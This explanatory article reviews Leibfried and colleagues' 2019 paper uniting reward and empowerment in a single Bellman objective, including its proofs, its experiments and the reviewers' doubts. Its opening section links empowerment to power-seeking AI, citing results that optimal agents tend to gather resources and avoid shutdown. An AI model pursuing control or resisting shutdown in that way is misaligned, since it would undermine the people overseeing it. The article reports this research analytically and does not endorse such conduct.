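# The Unified Bellman Principle for Reward and Empowerment (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019)

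## Reward, empowerment and the origin of the paper

In reinforcement learning, a program known as an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Empowerment measures, in the units of information theory, how much control an agent has over what happens next. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) combined the two in a single objective, proved that it has unique optimal values, and tested it on grid worlds and simulated robots. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2019.

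The paper does not discuss safety, but it is relevant to concerns about power-seeking AI. The usual concern is that a capable agent might gather resources and avoid shutdown because both help with nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), first posted in the same month as the conference, proved a version of this claim. An agent with an empowerment bonus is rewarded for control itself, so it needs no further goal to seek it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can come directly from maximising empowerment. They do not cite Leibfried and colleagues, so applying their argument to the 2019 paper's objective is an inference from its equations.

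### Reward and Bellman's equation

At each step the agent is in a state s, which for a robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and takes an action a. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward R(s, a). The agent tries to make the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … as large as possible on average. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 20, whereas without discounting the total would be infinite.

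The value of a state is the discounted total that an agent can expect from there onwards. Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, showed that the best achievable values obey a recursion:

V⋆(s) = max { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) }

The maximum is over the actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it can lead to. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now and land in a state worth nothing, or take nothing now and land in a state worth 2. With γ = 0.95, waiting is worth 1.9, so the agent waits and that is the state's value. With γ = 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the agent takes the point and the state's value is 1.

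V⋆ appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't give its value directly. The standard method starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to it until the values converge. The right-hand side, used as an update, is called the Bellman operator.

The maximum depends only on the value of the best action. A state with a hundred available actions is therefore worth no more than a state with one, if the best action in each has the same value. A reward-maximising agent keeps its options open only if some later reward depends on them.

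### Control as information

Empowerment is a way of counting the options themselves, and the arithmetic comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A random quantity X has an entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which measures how uncertain its outcome is. The entropy of a fair coin is log 2, or 0.69 nats. (The nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; 0.69 nats make one bit.) Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action A in state s and the state S′ that results, it is

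I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The term H(S′ | s) is large when the agent ends up in many different states. The term H(S′ | A, s) is the noise, meaning the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. If the state changes at random regardless of what the agent does, the agent has no empowerment, however many states it ends up in.

Mutual information is symmetric, so Leibfried and colleagues can write it in terms of the probability of the action, as the average of log [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)]. Here p is the inverse dynamics model, which gives the probability that the agent took action a, given the states before and after. If an observer can tell from the outcome which action the agent took, the action affected the outcome.

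The figure still depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always does the same thing has zero mutual information between action and outcome, however responsive its surroundings. Shannon's channel capacity gets rid of this dependence. It is the largest mutual information between the input and output of a communication channel that any choice of input probabilities can produce. Empowerment is the capacity of a channel whose input is the action and whose output is the next state:

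E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where the maximum runs over all possible action probabilities π(a | s). The general definition allows a sequence of several actions in place of A, but Leibfried and colleagues work mainly with a single step.

If an agent controls a lever with two positions, and each position always produces a different outcome, the agent's empowerment is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the lever produces the wrong outcome one time in ten, empowerment drops to 0.37 nats. If it does so half the time, empowerment is zero, because the outcome no longer depends on the position the agent chooses.

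In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, the noise term is zero, leaving only H(S′ | s). Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, so the agent maximizes it by reaching every available state with equal probability. Empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this result in *Empowerment*, a long introduction to the subject.

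For example, in the 2019 paper's grid worlds, the agent can move in any of eight directions or stay put. From an open cell, these nine actions lead to nine different cells, so the agent's empowerment is log 9 = 2.20 nats. Its empowerment near a wall depends on what happens when it walks into the wall. Leibfried and colleagues do not state their rule, but in the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent stays where it is. Under that rule, three of the nine actions lead out of a corner and the other six leave the agent there, so it can reach four cells and its empowerment is log 4 = 1.39 nats. From a cell against a straight wall, it can reach six cells, and its empowerment is log 6 = 1.79 nats.

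The corner also shows the effect of maximizing over action probabilities. An agent that chooses its nine moves with equal probability stays put two-thirds of the time, and the mutual information is 1.00 nat. To reach the maximum of 1.39 nats, it must give a probability of one quarter to each of the three moves that change its position and split the remaining quarter among the six that don't.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, call it a "pseudo-utility". It gives each state a score that depends only on the system's dynamics, not on reward. An agent in the middle of an empty room has an empowerment of 2.20 nats even if it never moves. Under the 2019 objective, by contrast, the agent earns its bonus for the mutual information under the policy it actually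 follows.

### From a substitute for reward to a supplement

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in a pair of papers in 2005. Both begin by criticising utility functions because engineers have to design and adjust them for each new system and task. In *Empowerment* (2005), they suggest that animals may have something more general. They reason that evolution can hardly rely on death alone to shape behaviour, since populations are often small, and that a creature would do better with a built-in measure of its own prospects that requires neither long experience nor knowledge of the whole world. They treat more sugar for a bacterium, higher rank for a chimpanzee and more money for a person as special cases of having more options.

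Work on empowerment used the language of power from the start. The companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), gives a rule of thumb for anyone who does not know what to do, which is to choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". It also notes that empowerment falls to zero once an agent is dead, because all its actions then have the same effect.

Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated empowerment on an infinite grid, where an agent can step in four directions or do nothing. The agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some of the paths and lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls the box's position. If it can push the box but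 cannot perceive it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box. Klyubin and colleagues changed only the box and the sensor between these cases, which is fair support for their claim that the measure adapts to a situation without redesign, at least in worlds this simple.

Empowerment's generality is also a limitation. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state a designer wants if that state is not a highly empowered one. A goal in a corner is the obvious example. Anyone with a particular task in mind has to specify it some other way, usually through reward.

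In NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019), Reviewer 3 remarks that combining reward with empowerment is "conceptually at odds" with the original proposal, which was to replace rewards with a universal objective. The reviewer found this ironic but did not treat it as a flaw, and is plainly right about the history. But the founders' school had already softened its position. By 2013 Salge and colleagues were hypothesising that empowerment produces behaviour useful for a range of goals, which allows an agent to have a goal as well.

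Leibfried and colleagues combined reward with empowerment because they hypothesised that a pull towards highly empowered states would help an agent find good behaviour early in training. At that stage the agent's policy is poor, and in a high-dimensional environment, such as the body of a simulated robot, it may find little reward. The hypothesis was reasonable, since earlier researchers had found that empowerment alone could get an agent to balance a pole with no explicit reward. However, it concerns only the speed of learning and gives no reason to value empowerment once the agent has learned its task. The objective nevertheless keeps the weight on empowerment constant. In their conclusion, Leibfried and colleagues name schedules that shift the balance between reward and empowerment during training as the most promising line of future research.

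Reviewer 2 was less sure of the premise, objecting that empowerment takes a lot of computation and that its benefit would be easier to see where an agent has to move between several tasks and can start each one already empowered. The published conclusion includes much the same suggestion. The committee wrote in its summary that all the reviewers liked the submission and recommended that NeurIPS accept it.

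### The authors

Felix Leibfried is the first of the paper's three authors. They wrote *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle* at PROWLER.io, a company in Cambridge, England, that later changed its name to Secondmind and lists the paper among its research. They thank Haitham Bou-Ammar for pointing them towards the idea of using empowerment.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya were well prepared for the suggestion, having published together since at least 2015 on agents with limited capacity to process information. That line of work typically penalises mutual information, so the agent loses reward when its actions depend closely on its current state. Empowerment instead gives the agent a bonus when the next state depends closely on its actions. Much of the mathematics carries over, which arguably explains why a team with this background reached a combined Bellman equation before the specialists in empowerment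 did.

Jordi Grau-Moya earned a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at two Max Planck institutes in Tübingen, Germany, and joined PROWLER.io in 2017 to develop techniques for tuning the behaviour of artificial agents. In June 2020, six months after the conference, Grau-Moya moved to DeepMind to work on AI safety. A 2023 paper from that period, written with Elliot Catt and others, introduced Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi build their argument about power-seeking on this agent. Grau-Moya has made no known public statement connecting the empowerment paper with safety.

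## What the mathematics proves

Leibfried and colleagues look for the policy π that makes this total as large as possible on average:

Σ γᵗ { α R(sₜ, aₜ) + β log [p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)] }

The sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first term is ordinary reward, with weight α, and the second is the empowerment bonus, with weight β. Neither weight can be negative. The bonus is β times the log of the ratio between p, the probability that the inverse dynamics model assigns to the action after seeing the next state, and π, the probability with which the agent chose it. If an agent takes an action with probability one quarter, and the next state shows with certainty that it took that action, the ratio is 4 and the bonus is β times log 4, or 1.39 nats. The bonus is zero when the next state provides no information about the action, because the ratio is then 1.

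The bonus at a single step can be negative, but its average, the mutual information, never is. For example, suppose an agent uses both positions of the two-position lever equally often, and the lever produces the wrong outcome one time in ten. When the lever works, the bonus is log (0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats. When it fails, the bonus is log (0.1/0.5) = −1.61 nats, because the outcome points to the wrong position. The average is 0.37 nats.

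### A bonus fixed in advance

Leibfried and colleagues also propose a simpler objective in two stages. The agent first solves the problem above with α = 0 and β = 1, so that only the information counts. The mutual information under the resulting policy gives a number for every state. In the second stage, the agent adds this number, times β, to its reward and learns a new policy. Since the bonus no longer changes, the second stage is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Bellman's original equation solves it.

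The equations imply that the two objectives can favour different behaviour. An agent that stands still in the middle of an empty room collects the fixed bonus at every step, but under the combined objective it collects nothing unless it keeps varying its actions.

### Why the combined objective is harder

In an ordinary problem, the rewards are settled before the agent chooses a policy. Here they are not, because Bayes's rule gives the inverse dynamics model as

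p(a | s′, s) = P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(s′ | s, b) π(b | s)

where the sum is over all actions b. The policy appears on the right-hand side. If the agent takes one action more often, it changes the bonus for every other action that can lead to the same state. So the best policy depends on the inverse model, and the inverse model depends on the policy.

A standard result in information theory gets round this. Replace p with a free function q(a | s′, s), which can be any guess at the action from the states before and after. For a given policy, the average of log (q/π) is never more than the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information when q = p. Maximising over q as well as π therefore leaves the problem unchanged, and the Bellman operator becomes

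B⋆V(s) = max Σ π(a | s) { α R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) ( β log [q(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)] + γ V(s′) ) }

where V is the current estimate of the values and the maximum is over both π and q. Finding both at once is awkward, but finding either one is easy if the other stays fixed.

### The two loops

The inner loop alternates between them. Given the policy, the best q comes from Bayes's rule, as above. Given q, the best policy is

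π(a | s) ∝ exp { (α/β) R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) ( log q(a | s′, s) + (γ/β) V(s′) ) }

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto separately published this kind of alternation in 1972, as a way of computing channel capacity. Leibfried and colleagues adapt the convergence proof to include reward and future value. Neither step can make the objective worse, and after M repetitions the shortfall from the true maximum is at most (β/M) log (1/π₀), where π₀ is the smallest probability in the starting policy. With nine equally likely actions and β = 1, 220 repetitions guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.01. The starting policy must give every action some probability, since an action that starts at zero stays there.

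In the corner of the grid world, three of the agent's nine moves are exits and the other six go nowhere. This example leaves out reward and future value and starts with all nine moves equally likely. If the agent has left the corner, its new position identifies the move, so q = 1 for each exit. If it has stayed, any of the other six moves could be responsible, so q = 1/6 for each. These values are the relative weights for the new policy, and they add up to 4. Dividing by 4 gives each exit a probability of 1/4, and the other six moves share the remaining 1/4. This is already the best policy, so the loop needs only one repetition here.

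Now suppose that the cells outside the corner have a discounted value 1 nat higher than the corner. The weight of each exit rises from 1 to e, or 2.72, and the agent stays put only 11 per cent of the time. The mutual information at this step falls slightly, from 1.39 to 1.32 nats, because the agent trades some of it for a better chance of reaching the higher-valued cells.

After the inner loop has converged, the outer loop updates the value of each state:

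V(s) ← β log Σ exp { (α/β) R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) ( log q(a | s′, s) + (γ/β) V(s′) ) }

This is a soft maximum. Bellman's original equation counts only the best action, while here the other actions also contribute, by an amount that depends on β. Suppose that in the earlier choice between 1 point now and a wait worth 1.9, the two actions lead to different states whose values stay fixed. With α = 1, the agent waits more than 99.9 per cent of the time when β = 0.1, but only 71 per cent when β = 1. At β = 1 the value of the state rises to 2.24, including 0.60 nats of bonus, but the agent's average return in points falls from 1.9 to 1.64. The policy that maximises the combined objective is therefore not generally the one that collects the most reward.

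### Why the values are unique

Leibfried and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that the optimal values exist and are unique. The proof starts by holding π and q fixed. Each update then adds a fixed amount to γ times an average of the next states' values, so i updates shrink the influence of the starting guess by a factor of γⁱ, and every starting guess leads to the same values. Leibfried and colleagues then show that the best of these values, over all choices of π and q, are a fixed point of the full operator, meaning another update leaves them unchanged. If there were two fixed points, each would have to be at least as large as the other in every state, so they would be equal.

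The second theorem gives the speed of convergence. If two sets of values differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after both are updated. For any given π and q, the reward and the bonus are the same in both calculations and cancel out, leaving γ times an average of the differences. Taking the maximum over π and q cannot widen the gap. The update is therefore a contraction, and each round of the outer loop multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

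If all values start at zero, the initial error is at most η/(1 − γ), where

η = α max |R| + β log |A|

and |A| is the number of actions, since the mutual information can't exceed log |A|. For nine actions with α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0.95, η is 2.20 and the initial error is at most 43.9. After 163 rounds the error could still be 0.0103, and after 164 it is at most 0.0098. So 164 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01. With γ = 0.99 the same accuracy takes up to 995.

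This count assumes that the inner loop fully converges each time. By the usual contraction argument, an error of δ in every inner solution can build up to δ/(1 − γ), which is 20δ when γ = 0.95. To keep this extra error below 0.01 as well, the worst-case bound requires about 4,400 inner repetitions in each outer round. Far fewer can be enough in practice, as in the corner.

In NeurIPS's published reviews, Reviewer 3 was surprised that nobody had proved this before and thought the section could be simpler. The contraction argument is indeed short, and it hardly depends on the bonus, as long as the bonus does not involve V. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) use the same argument for the opposite flow of information, from what an agent observes to what it does. Their inner problem is harder because the plasticity objective is convex in the policy, whereas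 the empowerment objective is concave, so the alternating loop reaches its global maximum. The best policies for plasticity are deterministic, and Lucas and Precup have to search through combinations of them. In their two-state test world, the agent that maximised plasticity ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

Leibfried and colleagues prove that the values are unique but claim only "at least one" optimal pair of π and q, because several pairs can be equally good. In the corner, for example, the agent can split its last quarter of probability among the six useless moves in any way without changing the mutual information. For the same reason, the empowerment bonus does not quite fit the general theory that Geist and colleagues published in 2019 and that *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) summarises. That theory adjusts the reward in each state by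 a function of the policy that must be strongly convex, which rules out ties between policies. The empowerment bonus allows ties whenever two actions have the same effect.

Both theorems assume bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and finite numbers of states and actions. The two loops also need the transition probabilities P. A robot with continuous joint movements has infinitely many states and actions, and it may have to learn P from experience. The error bound also fails for continuous actions, because log |A| is infinite. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that the neural-network version of the method converges.

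### Special cases and action entropy

With α = 1 and β approaching zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the method becomes Bellman's value iteration. With α = 0 and β = 1, the agent maximises only cumulative one-step empowerment. If γ also approaches zero, the value of a state is its one-step empowerment.

Other special cases come from restricting what q can depend on. If q is uniform over the actions, whatever the states before and after, the average bonus is β times the entropy of the policy, minus the constant β log |A|. This is entropy regularisation, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions random. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the main baseline in the 2019 experiments, uses this kind of bonus. The constant doesn't change the best policy unless the agent can influence when an episode ends.

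Entropy and empowerment are even closer than this suggests. The following derivation is not in the 2019 paper, but it needs only the definition of mutual information, which is also

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is the entropy of the policy, and the second is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the next state is known. If every action leads with certainty to a different state, the inverse model equals 1 for the action taken, the second term is zero, and the empowerment bonus equals the entropy bonus. The two bonuses differ only where different actions can lead to the same state, because their outcomes coincide or noise makes them overlap. With the lever that fails half the time, an agent can receive an entropy bonus of 0.69 nats for choosing at random, while its empowerment bonus is zero. In a grid world without rewards, entropy alone gives every cell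 a value of 43.9, while empowerment gives the corners lower values.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) point out in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that empowerment is at its maximum everywhere if each action leads to a distinct state, which is usually the case in simulations of continuous control with deterministic dynamics. In simulated robot tasks of this kind, the ideal empowerment bonus adds little to what SAC already does.

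### Penalising information and rewarding it

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, which Grau-Moya and Leibfried published with Vrancx earlier in 2019, works in the opposite direction. Entropy bonuses push an agent to spread its probability over all actions, even ones that are rarely useful. The method replaces the uniform distribution behind these bonuses with a learned one, ρ(a), which records how often the agent takes each action overall. The agent receives a penalty proportional to log [π(a | s) / ρ(a)], so the average penalty is proportional to the mutual information between states and actions. The paper reported significant improvements over standard baselines on 19 Atari games. Unlike the later empowerment bonus, the penalty fades during training so that it does not hold back the final policy.

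In the notation of the combined objective, ρ is a q that can depend on neither the state before the action nor the state after it. The log ratio, log (q/π), acts as a penalty when q cannot depend on the state after the action, because q can then at best match the policy and the average is zero or negative. When q can depend on that state, the best q can identify the action better than the policy alone does, so the average is zero or positive and the ratio acts as a bonus. The penalty and the bonus concern different information, so an agent could in principle have both.

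The penalty is harder to analyse. Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain in a companion paper, *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019), that ρ is an average over all states, so changing the policy in one state affects the penalty in every other. The standard tools for proving unique values and convergence therefore do not apply directly. In the empowerment problem, q depends on the current state, so the inner loop can solve each state separately, which makes the uniqueness proof fairly routine.

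Stas Tiomkin and Naftali Tishby had come close to the combined equation two years before. The main result of Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, combines reward with a cost on the information that flows from states to actions. Leibfried and colleagues include a similar formulation in their list of special cases. But Tiomkin and Tishby also derive a second equation, for information flowing from actions to states:

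I(s) = I(A; S′ | s) + average of I(s′)

This is cumulative one-step empowerment with α = 0, β = 1 and no discounting, and they solve it with much the same alternating steps. They used it to look for the best place for a fire station in a model city, and the map of information qualitatively resembled a map of each block's average distance to all the others. They demonstrated convergence by simulation. Without a discount factor, the sum can grow without limit and the contraction argument can't be used. Leibfried and colleagues improved on this second equation by adding reward, discounting and a proof of convergence.

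### One step or many

Reviewer 2 mainly asked how much the method loses by considering only one-step empowerment. The authors replied that they add up the one-step terms over time, so the agent takes account of the future and will cross a confined space to reach an open one. They also regarded the single step as a strength, because an agent that commits to a whole sequence of actions can't change course when something unexpected happens. The reviewer continued to recommend acceptance.

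The reply is right about foresight, but the sum does not measure the same thing as multi-step empowerment. In a deterministic world without discounting or reward, the update above makes the value of a state the logarithm of the number of different paths the agent can take from it, whereas five-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different places where the agent can end up. On an open grid with nine moves, five steps allow 9⁵ = 59,049 paths, or 10.99 nats, but only 121 destinations, or 4.80 nats. Counting paths brings the objective close to the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents maximise the entropy of their future paths. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies that principle to partly observable worlds.

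With no reward, an agent with the 2019 objective values having many choices at every step, but not the range of places those choices can eventually reach. For example, with γ = 0.95, cumulative one-step empowerment is 43.9 nats both on an endless open grid and in a closed world of nine cells where each of the nine actions leads to a different cell. The agent would therefore have no preference between them, even though five-step empowerment is 4.80 nats on the open grid and only 2.20 in the closed world.

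Multi-step empowerment has its own problems, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length and the usual version is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. Salge and colleagues note that Philippe Capdepuy proposed directed information, a measure that allows for feedback, and gave an example in which feedback increases empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, consider Capdepuy's version the right starting point because it is more general. Tiomkin and Tishby showed that the undiscounted sum of one-step terms is itself a directed information, which supports the 2019 approach. However, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, describe the proper multi-step definition as still under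 debate.

Long horizons also make multi-step empowerment less informative. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) studied a grid world where an agent could reach most cells from anywhere within 32 steps, so nearly every cell had the same score. They propose adding up the empowerment for one step, two steps and so on, with less weight on longer horizons. Their measure would distinguish the open grid from the closed world of nine cells, but it requires a separate channel capacity for every horizon, whereas Leibfried and colleagues need only the one-step channel.

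## What the experiments show

Leibfried and colleagues tested the exact method on two small grid worlds to check that it computes the right values. They then ran a neural-network version on eight simulated robot tasks, and only these experiments test whether empowerment helps an agent learn.

### Two grid worlds

Both worlds measure 16 by 16 cells, and the agent has the nine moves described earlier. In the deterministic world every move works as intended, γ is 0.95, and the agent earns 2 points for reaching a goal in the lower left. Leibfried and colleagues computed the value of every cell for a series of weights, from α = 0 and β = 1 to α = 1 and β = 0. They stopped the outer loop once no value changed by more than 0.0005 between rounds. The error is then at most about 0.01 by the contraction argument, provided the inner loop is exact.

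With empowerment alone, values are highest in the open area at the upper right and lowest near corners and dead ends. As the weight moves to reward, the high values shift towards the goal. With reward alone, values are highest near the goal and lowest far from it. The goal and the open area are at opposite ends of this grid, so reward and empowerment lead the agent in different directions.

In the noisy world a door joins two rooms, and the goal is in the upper right. Reaching the goal adds 1 point and ends the episode, while each step subtracts 1 point. A move reaches the intended cell 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise the agent lands one cell away from it, horizontally (30 per cent), vertically (30 per cent) or diagonally (20 per cent). With γ = 0.6, a reward ten steps away counts 0.6 per cent as much as the same reward now.

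If errors in opposite directions are equally likely, this much noise cuts the agent's empowerment in a cell far from any wall by about half, from 2.20 nats to 1.04, as calculated from the definition of channel capacity. The agent reaches the maximum of 1.04 nats by using only the four diagonal moves, whose outcomes overlap least.

With empowerment alone, values in the noisy world are highest in the middle of each room and at the door between them. They are low near walls and corners, and also at the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and the agent can collect no further bonus. With reward alone, the goal is attractive because ending the episode stops the penalty for each step.

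In the published NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 3 called the grid example "not very illuminating". The submitted version had only the noisy world. Leibfried and colleagues added the deterministic one in response to Reviewer 2's question about one-step empowerment, because a γ of 0.6 could make the method seem short-sighted. The new map corrects that impression, but both maps show final values, so they provide no evidence about how quickly an agent learns.

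### Replacing exact computation with neural networks

The empowered actor-critic (EAC) replaces exact tables with five neural networks. One is the actor, the policy that chooses actions. Two form the critic, which estimates how good those actions are. V(s) estimates the value of a state, and Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in that state, excluding the current step's bonus. The other two networks are the inverse dynamics model p and a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

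After each step in the simulator, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory called a replay buffer. It then draws a random batch of past steps and adjusts each network slightly. The empowerment bonus for an action is

f(s, a) = average of log p(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s)

where the average is over the next states s′ that the transition model predicts. Training moves Q(s, a) towards αr + γV(s′), and moves V(s) towards the average of Q(s, a) + βf(s, a) over the actions that the current policy would take. It also makes the policy favour actions for which Q(s, a) + βf(s, a) is high.

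EAC needs the transition model because it has to score actions that the agent has not taken. The buffer contains the results of actions that earlier versions of the policy chose, so EAC has to predict the next state to calculate the bonus for a new action. SAC doesn't need a transition model because its bonus, −log π(a | s), depends only on the policy. According to *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most empowerment methods rely on explicit models of the environment's dynamics.

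The transition model in the experiments predicts an average next state with a fixed spread of 0.00001, so it can't learn that some actions have unreliable outcomes. For the lever that produces the wrong outcome one time in ten, with outcomes of 0 and 1, the model would learn to predict 0.1 for one position and 0.9 for the other. The inverse model trains on these predictions, so it could tell the positions apart perfectly, giving a bonus of 0.69 nats instead of the correct 0.37. The error matters little in the simulated robot tasks, where the physics is deterministic, but it would matter for a real robot.

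Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment (ACIE) is the neural-network version of the two-stage objective. A copy of EAC supplies the bonus for another algorithm, SAC in the experiments. Unlike the exact method, ACIE trains both algorithms at once, so the bonus changes while SAC is learning from it.

### Eight simulated robot tasks

Leibfried and colleagues tested EAC and ACIE on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use to compare control algorithms. Three were pendulum tasks, which involve balancing or swinging up a pole, and five used walking or running robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. They compared the results with those of SAC, DDPG and PPO, three established algorithms that don't learn a model of the environment. Each algorithm ran for 500,000 steps with ten different seeds for the random number generator. The discount factor was 0.99.

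Leibfried and colleagues set the weights to α = 10 and β = 0.1 throughout. They chose these values through initial experiments on HalfCheetah and one of the pendulum tasks, so the other six tasks are the fairer test. They also limited ACIE's bonus to between −20 and 20.

The two empowered methods, EAC and ACIE, initially learned faster than the baselines in all three pendulum tasks. EAC clearly improved early learning in Ant, and ACIE helped SAC in Hopper and Humanoid. EAC beat PPO and DDPG in every task except Hopper, but Ant had no DDPG result for comparison because the DDPG implementation failed to learn there. Neither EAC nor ACIE was consistently better than SAC.

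The main plots show the highest reward achieved so far, using an average over the last 100 episodes. These curves can never fall, so they hide any loss of performance later in training, but they are reasonable evidence that an algorithm reached a good policy at some point. Leibfried and colleagues also published plots of the raw rewards, which can fall and are therefore a better guide to whether the algorithm kept that policy.

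Leibfried and colleagues were not surprised that the bonus sometimes failed to help. A task can give high rewards in states with low empowerment, as the deterministic grid world clearly does, and the two signals then partly conflict. This explanation is plausible for the robots too, but it is untested because the paper doesn't measure how reward and empowerment are related in any of the eight tasks.

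### Doubts about the evidence

Reviewer 1 accepted the theory but recommended rejection because SAC scored about 4,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 8,000 in the original SAC paper. A weak baseline would make the new methods look better than they are. Leibfried and colleagues replied that other researchers, including one of SAC's creators, had found the same low scores. The simulated cheetah occasionally flips over with some seeds. Randomising every seed gave low scores, while fixing the seed for sampling actions at zero gave high ones. They also said that the earlier SAC papers had averaged only five seeds, and that their SAC scores matched published ones on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid.

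This is a good response to the objection that the baseline was unfair, since all the algorithms ran with the same seed settings. It also shows that the scores are fragile, if changing the seed can double them.

Reviewer 3 thought that empowerment added little to SAC or even made its policies worse, and suggested that MuJoCo might be poorly suited to showing its benefits. In reply, the authors claimed significant improvements in six tasks and early improvements over SAC in the other two. The published paper is more cautious. The reply also doesn't distinguish between EAC and ACIE, so empowerment has two chances to beat SAC in each task. If all three methods were equally good, one of the two empowered methods would still come first in about five of the eight tasks by chance. The plots show standard errors, but the paper reports no significance tests.

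Reviewer 3 raised the score after the reply, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. Reviewer 1's published review still recommends rejection.

Reviewer 2 asked whether errors in the learned models might hurt performance, and the authors said they had not investigated this. Such errors might also have contributed to the gains. The extra models influence the policy only through the bonus, and the gains appear early in training, when the models have seen little data. At that stage, the bonus could reflect the models' errors as much as the agent's control. The authors could have tested this by giving SAC a bonus from models trained on shuffled data, or by comparing the learned bonus with the true mutual information in a small environment.

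EAC's early lead may have a simpler explanation in the settings. SAC, as first published, fixes the weight of its entropy bonus at 1 and scales the reward instead. The baseline's reward scale was 10, so reward had ten times the weight of entropy. In EAC, α is 100 times β. If the empowerment bonus is close to an entropy bonus, as it should be in deterministic physics, then EAC is roughly SAC with a tenth of the weight on entropy relative to reward. A run of SAC with a reward scale of 100 would test this, but the paper does not include one.

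ACIE is a cleaner comparison because it adds its bonus to SAC itself. However, it helped in Hopper and Humanoid, where the episode ends if the robot falls. In these tasks, any positive bonus at each step rewards the robot for staying upright, whether or not the bonus measures control. Testing a constant bonus of the same average size would have helped show whether measuring control made a difference.

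The plots also measure training in simulator steps, not computing time. EAC trains two more networks than a comparable SAC agent, and ACIE trains an EAC agent as well as a SAC agent, so either method could take longer to run than SAC even if it needs fewer steps.

Other researchers would need the code to settle these questions easily. In their reply to the reviewers, the authors said they had started their company's internal process for releasing it, but the published paper doesn't link to any code. The paper does include pseudocode and most of the settings, and Reviewer 1 thought the results could be replicated from the text.

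### Later tests with sparse rewards

The MuJoCo tasks give the agent some reward at almost every step, so it can learn without a bonus. Later researchers studied tasks with sparse rewards, where an agent may explore for a long time before it receives any reward.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, trained simulated robot arms to lift a box, a cylinder or a sphere, with a reward only once the object was high enough. Like EAC, their method uses one-step mutual information under the policy the robot follows. Unlike EAC, it counts only the effect on the object, so the robot can't earn the bonus just by moving its own arm.

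A random policy rarely touches the object, which leaves the empowerment networks with little to learn from. Dai and colleagues therefore started with a curiosity bonus, which rewards outcomes the robot can't predict, and gradually shifted the weight to empowerment. PPO without any bonus received almost no reward. The combined bonus produced faster learning than curiosity alone in all four lifting tasks. This is better evidence for empowerment than the 2019 comparison because both methods included the curiosity bonus. In a separate pick-and-place task, three of the ten runs reached a success rate of about 100 per cent. Hindsight experience replay improved faster at first but did not reach 60 per cent in any run.

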